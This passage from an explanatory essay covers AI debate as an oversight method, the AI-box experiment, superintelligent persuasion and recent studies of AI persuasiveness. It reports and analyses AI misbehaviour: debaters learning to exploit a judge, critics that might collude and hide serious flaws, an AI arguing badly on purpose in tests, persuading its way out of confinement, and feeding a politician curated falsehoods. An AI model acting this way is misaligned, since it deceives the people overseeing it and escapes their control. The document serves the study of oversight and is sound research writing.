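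This is a problem for debate because an argument has to end in something the judge can check. If an AI predicts how a protein will fold based on millions of others, its argument may end in "proteins like this usually fold like that", and breaking this into smaller claims may not help the judge check it. Barnes and Christiano similarly distinguished knowing something by step-by-step reasoning from knowing it by generalising from data, and meant debate for the first kind. The judge could still test the AI's predictions in a laboratory, but then most of the evidence would come from the experiments rather than the debate.

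Lechner and colleagues also show that the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept, and that her mistakes can do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary training. In a standard model of learning, 20 wrong labels add roughly 20 mistakes, plus a smaller amount. In some debates, a learner that would make 50 mistakes with a perfect judge could make on the order of 1,000 if the judge got 20 verdicts wrong. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in practice.

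### Early experiments

The first experiment, from 2018, used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing a few pixels to an AI judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not.

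Most experiments over the next few years used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, people who read one or two rounds of argument about a story didn't answer significantly better than people who read none. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters, who had read the story while the judges had not. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

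In all of these experiments, the debaters' advantage was access to information the judge couldn't see. A single quotation from the story may therefore settle the question. A debater whose advantage was better reasoning might not have such simple evidence to show. When researchers let judges see all the information, the results were mixed.

### Debate as a training signal

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports tests on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger AI proposed an answer, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct, as a judge might when deciding what to reward in training. No information was hidden from the judge. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger AI also said whether it agreed and why. The last column gives the change in a score out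 of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
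| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first three pairs worked on programs and the last two on puzzles. A simpler prompt halved the first pair's gain, to 7.3 points. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs gained, since the first pair had the smallest gap and gained about as much as the others. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to show more than a plausible pattern. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

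These judges only labelled answers. A debater that learns from a judge's verdicts can also learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

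Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers scored 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak because, where nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Debate alone didn't lead the judge to the truth. In early runs the critic learned that the judge favoured long criticisms, and it soon won almost every debate whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit was enough here because the researchers knew the right answers and could see what was going wrong. The limit also stops an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

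### Do people judge debates well?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The experiments covered topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic.

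Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement with debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because those judges began below the 50% they would have got by guessing. If the debates had only made them guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points on average. The percentages imply that there were about 92 judges, and with that many, guessing would produce a score of 57.6% or more about one time in eleven. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance.

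Another group read a debate on one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the uncertainty range was 49% to 67%, so they may have applied what they learned or simply guessed.

People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right here than in the experiments with explanations. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, but the most confident quarter or so were right 75% of the time. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

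AI judges mostly didn't benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of these judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled.

The large gap between the human judges and Claude Opus 4.5 was mostly in knowledge. The judges could follow every step of the argument, and anyone with a search engine could have settled most of these questions. The programming and mathematics experiments involved real gaps in ability, but only between AI systems, and on problems whose answers the researchers already knew.

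### Deception Chess

Researchers can use chess to test a gap in ability between people. *Deception Chess* describes a 2023 game inspired by a test Yudkowsky had proposed. A weak player played against a chess program with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose. He was rated roughly 800–900 and his advisers roughly 1500–1600, a gap at which the stronger player would normally score about 98%. The program's strength was somewhere between his and theirs.

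The player won. He said that judging the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of them, and that he avoided anything that looked risky. But he didn't work out whom to trust, and was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He was also lucky. At one point all the advisers privately thought a certain queen move was best, so one of the liars invented a danger to dissuade him from playing it. The danger turned out to be real, so he avoided a move that might have lost him the game.

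In a second game, the player was a beginner and the advisers had ratings of about 1900. This time the player was sure that one of the liars was lying, and he correctly identified the other when the organiser told him there were two. But he ran short of time, followed a liar's advice to capture a rook even though the honest adviser called the move a terrible blunder, and lost. The advisers found it hard to explain specific lines of play to a beginner, so they relied on general principles, which the liars could use just as well.

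The organiser never held a third game, so the results prove little. They do show that identifying the liar and making good decisions don't always go together. Unlike debaters, the advisers had no rule that narrowed their disagreement to a single checkable point, and the second game suggests how much a beginner might need one.

### What if the advisers cooperate?

Debate works only if the advisers oppose each other. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs could predict one another's behaviour by reasoning about each other's code, and so could act as a single agent even if people had set them against each other. If two debaters both wanted a dangerous plan to go ahead, the one assigned to attack it could raise a minor fault, lose the debate, and never mention the serious fault.

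Irving and colleagues set the rewards so that one debater's gain is the other's loss, which means a debater that knows of a serious flaw in its opponent's argument can win by revealing it. They reject rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the two could then agree on the same lie. They also consider that a debater might hack the system so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but the researchers admit to some unease about relying on that.

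The reply works as long as the debaters want to win. The theorems show that honesty is the best strategy for a debater with that goal, but they don't cover one that would lose a debate to achieve something else, which is the kind Yudkowsky worries about. Using the same model for both sides, as Kenton and colleagues did, makes the problem worse, because two copies with the same hidden goal could cooperate without exchanging messages. Kenton and colleagues found that training could overcome a prompt telling the model to misbehave, but a model following an instruction isn't protecting a goal of its own.

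Developers could use debaters from different companies, though these might still share goals if their training was similar. They could also plant flaws in plans and see whether the critic reports them. If it reported all of 200 planted flaws, the developers could be 95% confident that it fails to report fewer than 1.5% of flaws of that kind. But a critic would also report all 200 if it could tell which flaws were planted, or if it hid only the few flaws that served its own purposes.

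## Could a superintelligence talk a person into anything?

Planting flaws can show whether a critic reports what it finds, but a person still has to read the report and decide what to do. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could control that decision through text alone. In 2002 he tried to demonstrate this by playing the AI himself.

### The AI-box experiment

A common proposal for handling a dangerous AI was to keep it on a sealed computer, where it could only exchange text with its makers until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would talk them into letting it out. People told him that nothing an AI said could make them let it out, since they could always say no. He offered to test this in a private chat of at least two hours. He would play the AI, the other person would play the gatekeeper, and he would pay $10 if the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the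 end.

After two games, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for other players. The gatekeeper can resist by arguing, stubbornly refusing or dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up and can't consult friends. The AI player can lie, and decides how any test inside the game turns out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one that works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more.

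Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell for $10 and David McFadzean for $20. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more, which he played after people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. All he has said about his method is that it involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

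Other people have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found uninteresting. A reader suggested meeting every offer with the same polite refusal, which would make the game "basically being bored for two hours". In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) was certain of beating a housemate called Ra but gave in after about four hours.

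### What secret games can show

Because the players keep the conversations secret, nobody else can tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Readers of Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might have given in for a bribe or to make the public take the danger of AI more seriously. Gatekeepers who win easily may also not write about it. Suppose 100 pairs play and the AI player wins five times. If all five of those games are published but only ten of the others are, the AI player will have won one in three of the published games.

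Yudkowsky probably didn't win by collusion, since he would then have been unlikely to risk his reputation in later games he could lose. But the money seems to have mattered. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had decided beforehand not to care about the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play as gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against $1,000, but predicted that nobody would accept.

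Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that people couldn't read them and say they would never have fallen for that particular argument. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They can still disprove the claim, made by some people, that no words could make them open the box, because one genuine case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Rare failures also matter for security. If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each guard, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of persuading at least one of a hundred guards.

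The game is easier for the AI player than the real situation in one important way, because the gatekeeper knows that opening the box will hurt nobody. It is harder in other ways, because the player has human abilities and usually only two hours. The results are decent evidence that people overestimate how well they can predict their own resistance, but they are very little evidence about whether a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

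### Searching a mind for weaknesses

Yudkowsky has since made a broader case in a dialogue written as a quiz show, where a sceptic and a more experienced contestant guess what a superintelligence could do. One question is whether it could steal a device's secret key by filming a power light. Human researchers have already done this, though the sceptic says it obviously couldn't be done. Each step of encryption draws a slightly different amount of power, which makes the light flicker, and a camera that scans its image line by line can measure the flicker many times per frame. The researchers recovered a phone's key by filming the power light on speakers plugged into the same USB hub as the phone.

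The sceptic says that people are stubborn and can refuse to believe whatever a superintelligence wants them to believe. The other contestant thinks this pictures the AI as a debater who has to overcome that stubbornness by argument. He compares it instead to a security expert who sees the brain as a system of parts and searches for any sequence of inputs that produces the result the expert wants.

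On this view, the AI can also exploit a person's stubbornness. For example, an AI trying to keep a man talking might tell him he was too weak-minded to resist it. Out of pride, he would conclude that no conversation could harm him and keep talking. The sceptic in the dialogue reaches much the same conclusion, and is sure he reached it on his own because his opponent so plainly wanted him to believe the opposite.

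The comparison with computer security is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that a route into a particular mind exists or that an AI could find it. The attack through the power light needed the phone to keep using its key for about an hour. Attackers can also practise on identical phones, but nobody has a spare copy of the gatekeeper. An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people still gets a lot of practice on similar minds. It also wouldn't need to be able to talk people into *anything*. It may be enough to get a man to continue a conversation, which is much easier than getting him to poison his children.

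Believers in this kind of ability also point to the best human persuaders. Most people are susceptible to some preacher, salesman or cult leader, even though each one fails with most people. An AI that could choose the right manner for each listener might therefore succeed with nearly everyone. Sceptics reply that most politicians rise to power only once or twice, which suggests that they were in the right place at the right time, and that hypnosis mostly works on people who want it to. Both points seem fair. Combining the skills of many persuaders would help only as far as skill explains their success.

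It is hard to say what evidence could count against Yudkowsky's view. He accepts that a superintelligence would have limits. In the quiz show, the correct answer to whether it could travel much faster than light is no, because physics seems to forbid it and because faster aliens would probably have reached Earth already. But no one knows of a comparable limit on persuading people. His claim would become less likely if AI systems stopped becoming more persuasive as they became more capable, or if gatekeepers with a lot of money at stake always resisted them. He could still say that a better system would succeed.

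The argument about stubbornness also applies to too many beliefs. If an AI could lead a man to think he was invincible, it could equally lead him to think he was helpless and should leave every decision to the AI. He can't work out which belief to give up from the possibility of manipulation alone, though that possibility does suggest that feeling sure is weak evidence that a belief is true.

### How much being convinced is worth

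Goldman's way of measuring how strongly an expert's opinion counts as evidence also works for the feeling of being convinced. When an AI argues for a claim and the listener ends up convinced, the odds that the claim is true should be multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{false})}$$

The table shows what this means for someone who starts out 50% confident. The human expert in the first row is as reliable as each adviser in the earlier drug example.

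| Speaker | Convinces the listener if the claim is true | Convinces the listener if it is false | Confidence the listener should have if convinced | Confidence the listener should have if not convinced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A good human expert | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| A very persuasive AI | 99% | 98% | 50.3% | 33% |
| A perfect persuader | 100% | 100% | 50% | This never happens |

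The AI in the second row is better than the human expert at convincing listeners of true claims. But a listener who finds its argument convincing has almost no evidence that the claim is true, because the AI is almost as likely to convince them of a false one. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.99/0.98, or nearly 1, compared with 0.9/0.3, or 3, for the expert. If the AI were a perfect persuader, being convinced would be no evidence of truth, however good the argument seemed.

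This holds even if the AI never lies. Suppose a perfect persuader argues only for true claims. The fact that it is arguing for a claim is then excellent evidence that the claim is true, but a listener who knew this about the AI could stop after hearing the claim. The argument would add no further evidence, and the listener would be trusting the AI as Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert.

A listener can do better by relying on a test that the AI's eloquence can't affect, such as a proof checker. Before the conversation begins, the listener should also decide what to require, because someone who has just been convinced by an argument will probably think it deserves an exception.

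Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would convince people of false claims. Researchers can measure this for an ordinary model by instructing it to argue for some false claims, but a superintelligence trying to gain people's trust could deliberately argue badly in such a test.

### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

A speaker can influence even a listener who reasons perfectly and hears nothing false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

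If he ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict the 30% who are guilty. He does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

| Outcome of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict |
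| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The evidence doesn't increase her number of correct verdicts. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the evidence, she is still right about 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones.

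An AI that chose which experiments to run on a new drug could steer a regulator in the same way, without hiding or falsifying a result. The economist Tadepalli connects this model to the dangers of persuasive AI in a note titled *Bayesian persuasion*.

The same mathematics also limits what the prosecutor can do. A rational judge's beliefs may go up or down after she sees the evidence, but on average they have to equal the belief she started with. Here she ends up at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%. If *p* is her starting belief and *t* is the level of confidence at which she acts, then

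$$P(\text{she acts}) \le \frac{p}{t}$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the limit is 60%, which the prosecutor reaches. If the judge required 90% confidence, he could get at most 33 of 100 defendants convicted, and 30 of those 33 would be guilty.

Now suppose a perfectly rational gatekeeper who understands an AI's strategy starts out 1% confident that the AI is safe, and will release it only if she becomes 99% confident. The AI could get her to release it only about 1% of the time, which is hardly more often than she should expect it to be safe. So a superintelligence couldn't talk her into anything it wanted. Real gatekeepers make mistakes in reasoning, and they wouldn't know how a superintelligence had chosen what to tell them. Yudkowsky's argument is about those weaknesses, so this result doesn't answer it. But it does show that people can protect themselves to some extent by demanding stronger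 evidence before they do anything drastic.

### Refusing to be convinced

One way to demand more is to stop responding to arguments altogether. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends doing this on some subjects in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought Velikovsky was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed equally decisive, but the replies to those rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

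Reading other eccentric historians finally helped him. They all seemed to have proved their theories too, but their theories contradicted one another, so he knew that at least some false arguments in this field sounded perfect to him. He decided to believe the archaeology professors and ignore any argument to the contrary, however good it seemed. This is correct by the formula above, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, he should keep the belief he started with.

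Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thinks most people are right to be more cautious, because any clever politician or swindler could out-argue them, and that they protect themselves by rejecting anything that sounds weird. He suggests that engineers may be overrepresented among terrorists partly because they have never had a bad experience with an argument too clever for them.

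A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of a 1927 US Supreme Court decision that upheld a law allowing the state to sterilise people it considered unfit. The student had been reading the arguments for such laws and found them very convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. He may have judged the question better because he was less open to argument, though the student considered him wrong about almost everything else.

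Refusing to be convinced works well only if a person's starting beliefs are good. Alexander accepts this drawback, and says that the few people who follow strange arguments are the only ones who can discover that everybody else is wrong about something basic. The drawback would be much greater with a superintelligence, because its most valuable discoveries would probably sound weird. A doctor who ignored every argument from it would be safe from its lies, but would never learn about a cure that contradicted the textbooks.

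Alexander's fallback, relying on professors who can evaluate what he can't, would also be weaker. If the professors were listening to the same AI, it might already have convinced them. He praises medicine for requiring many studies before doctors adopt new ideas. Studies would still help, since whether patients recover doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

### Are people really so gullible?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than most accounts suggest. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) argues that if humans are reasonably well adapted, they should be vigilant about what others tell them, and that experiments show they have mechanisms that do this well. According to UnHerd, he reviewed the evidence on Nazi propaganda and concluded that most Germans were not taken in by it. He also found that people who say the earth is flat keep this belief separate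 from the rest of their lives. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a page about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, attributes false confessions and belief in quack medicine to bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are vigilant, but does not accept that this makes deception rare or usually unsuccessful. This seems the right criticism here. Burglars get into some houses even though most people lock their doors. Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to look for bugs in mechanisms that usually work.

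Mercier's historical evidence is about human persuaders, who mostly sent the same message to everyone. If vigilance evolved to deal with human liars, it might not work against a far more capable speaker who could hold a separate conversation with each person. His work is a good reason to doubt that people will believe whatever a moderately clever AI tells them, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a superintelligence could persuade them to believe.

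Evolution may also have made people good at persuading. In the discussion of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one writer suggests that humans have faced far more evolutionary pressure to persuade than to do mathematics, so AI should surpass them at mathematics first. The writer was already unsure about this because language models were fairly persuasive, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, has since reported experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. But an AI that argues better than experts may still be far from able to control any listener. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, observes that present models change minds the way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments.

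### An adviser who is usually right

A superintelligence might not need special power over minds if people already relied on it. In an early 2026 discussion, an alignment researcher imagined a busy politician whose AI tells her that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The claim is false, but the AI has an excellent record. She once ignored its warning about a bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

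Over the next month, a think-tank report and many letters from voters seem to confirm the story, but the AI has written or influenced all of them. When she asks it for arguments against its claim, it gives her the weakest ones. She might catch the lie if she checked it, but she has no reason to treat it differently from the AI's many surprising claims that turned out to be true.

The researcher thought such an AI could get people to do slightly crazy things, which might be enough, but couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. A politician who distrusted her AI might also lose to rivals who trusted theirs. Other AIs could expose the lie, but only if their goals led them to and someone had given them a way to reach her.

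Another researcher was less worried. Politicians already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate dangers in their own fields or have political biases, and democracies survive this. He expected AI to cause similar problems, unless events became too complicated for politicians to follow even with help from advisers who disagreed with each other. He also doubted that "persuasion" was the right word, because he thought the problem was people's temptation to defer to a more competent system.

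The first researcher replied that human advisers do limited harm because each reaches only a few politicians, who still do most of their own thinking. An AI that summarised every document and drafted every letter would take over much of that thinking. By the end, the researchers largely agreed that people would be tempted to defer to a strong enough AI on every question of strategy.

The disagreement over the word matters for choosing a defense. If the danger came from irresistible arguments, training people to resist them might help. Such training would do little for the politician, who never hears an argument she ought to resist. She needs some information that hasn't passed through the AI, such as a conversation with the adviser himself.

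### When the AI means no harm

The politician's AI intends to mislead her, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that an AI could damage people's values even while sincerely trying to help them. He compares human values to image classifiers, the AI systems that recognise objects in pictures. Classifiers work well on ordinary photographs, but someone who searches for the right tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. Dai suspects that people can likewise rely on their values only in situations fairly close to the ones they know.

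An AI trying to find out what people want most could end up searching for such mistakes without meaning to. It might offer entertainment as irresistible as a drug, or give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up. If someone asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an extremely persuasive but wrong argument. The philosophers who graded an AI's ethical arguments in the earlier example would face this risk even if the AI had no wish to deceive them.

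Other alignment researchers agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, but disagreed about how serious and urgent the problem is. One pointed out that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when a conclusion clashes with their intuitions. Dai accepted that this gives some protection, but noted that reasoning and intuition often go wrong in the same direction. He thought cults and conspiracy theories showed that even human persuaders could overcome both.

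Someone else asked how a person's values could be mistaken if those values are what decide whether something is good. Dai had no complete answer, but he suggested that some values seem more arbitrary than others. For instance, a value that somebody has because a cosmic ray hit their brain seems to have less authority than one they learned as a child or can support with a deep philosophical argument. A value acquired from a clever but faulty argument is a harder case, because the person would say it had excellent support.

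Dai also expects deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence. An AI trying to change people's values can check whether they now hold the new ones, so it can learn from every attempt. An AI trying to protect people has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. It could block all outside messages, but then its users would never hear arguments that might improve their values. People with simple, fixed values would lose little from this, so they would have an advantage over people still uncertain about what is right.

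A well-meaning AI that understood all this would often need to ask its users what they wanted in situations they had never considered, but its explanation of the situation could change what they wanted. If it was very cautious, it could hardly do anything, and if it wasn't cautious enough, it might corrupt the values it was trying to serve.

Dai's proposed remedy is a better theory of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which AI systems could then use to help people notice their own errors. He has called for a pause in AI development, probably lasting decades, to give people time to find one. A critic objected that many people would judge such a theory by whether it agreed with their existing beliefs, and that the only way to change their minds might be to use tactics that could convince them of anything. Dai thought this quite possible, but hoped that the right answer would become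 clearer once people understood philosophy better. If an AI did most of the work of developing the theory, people would have to decide whether to accept the AI's argument for how arguments should be judged.

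## How persuasive are AI systems now, and does persuasion track truth?

In the AI-box games, a person played the AI, and the players kept their conversations secret. Researchers have since recorded tens of thousands of conversations in which real AI systems tried to change people's minds. The systems are more persuasive than expert humans in these experiments, and they can move people towards false beliefs about as far as they can move them away from false beliefs. Their influence outside the laboratory seems much smaller.

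### AI systems against champion debaters

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans for each before collecting data. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

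The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a tournament among 1,154 others, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals that everyone argued for and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, except among the ordinary workers.

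| Persuader | Points people moved | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness could easily be due to chance. The best individual, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI.

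In the fourth experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, objects that fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but both groups had the same £1 to give from, so it doesn't explain why the AI's effect was three times the canvassers'. A stronger objection is that canvassers usually talk to people in person, so the experiment may have put them at a disadvantage.

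### Winning by writing more

The AI systems sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI systems to human speed and message length. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (uncertainty range −1.7 to 1.6).

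Multiplying message length by the number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for an unrestricted AI, 350 for a restricted one and 280 for a coached debater. The unrestricted AI used more than five times as many words but gained only about four more points. So it probably didn't win through special insight into which words would work on a particular listener. A champion debater who could type at superhuman speed and had every relevant fact to hand might do just as well.

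The extra words contained extra claims. Fact-checking software counted about 37 checkable claims in a conversation with an unrestricted AI and about 12 with a restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds. Persuasion differs from manipulation because it gives listeners reasons they can inspect. Each claim is such a reason in principle, but nobody can inspect reasons at that rate.

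The tie doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the AI's lead, because the limits also made the AI seem more human. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments in which people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. People who argue back have to think of reasons for their own view, which makes them harder to persuade. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The restricted AI may therefore have lost some of its lead because people argued back more. The human experts also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which they could do in a real campaign.

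### More persuasive and less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had already found a link between information and persuasion. The study covered 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about the listener added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people have worried about personalised propaganda.

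Software checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training also tended to lower accuracy where it increased persuasion.

| Change to the model | Change in points people moved | Change in share of accurate claims |
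| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Imitating about 9,000 earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 points |

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

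The falsehoods may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than before, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The falsehoods may appear because a model pushed to produce more and more claims starts to run out of true ones.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind and with the feeling of having learned a lot. These people were much like a judge who finds an explanation clear but has no other way to check it.

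Experiments with real candidates gave similar results. In one before the 2024 US election, Trump supporters who chatted for about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who chatted with a pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research by Vargiu and Nai (2025), notes that the chatbots made less reliable factual claims when they argued for right-wing positions.

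### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The most hopeful results concern conspiracy theories, which people are often thought to believe regardless of the evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 talk with participants and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a later study of what causes the effect, reports that it persisted when the researchers told people the AI was trying to persuade them, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. The effect weakened substantially only when they removed the facts and arguments. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not substantially weaken it, which suggests that persuasion doesn't depend only on how much the AI says. Perhaps a few facts are enough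 if they address a believer's own reasons for believing.

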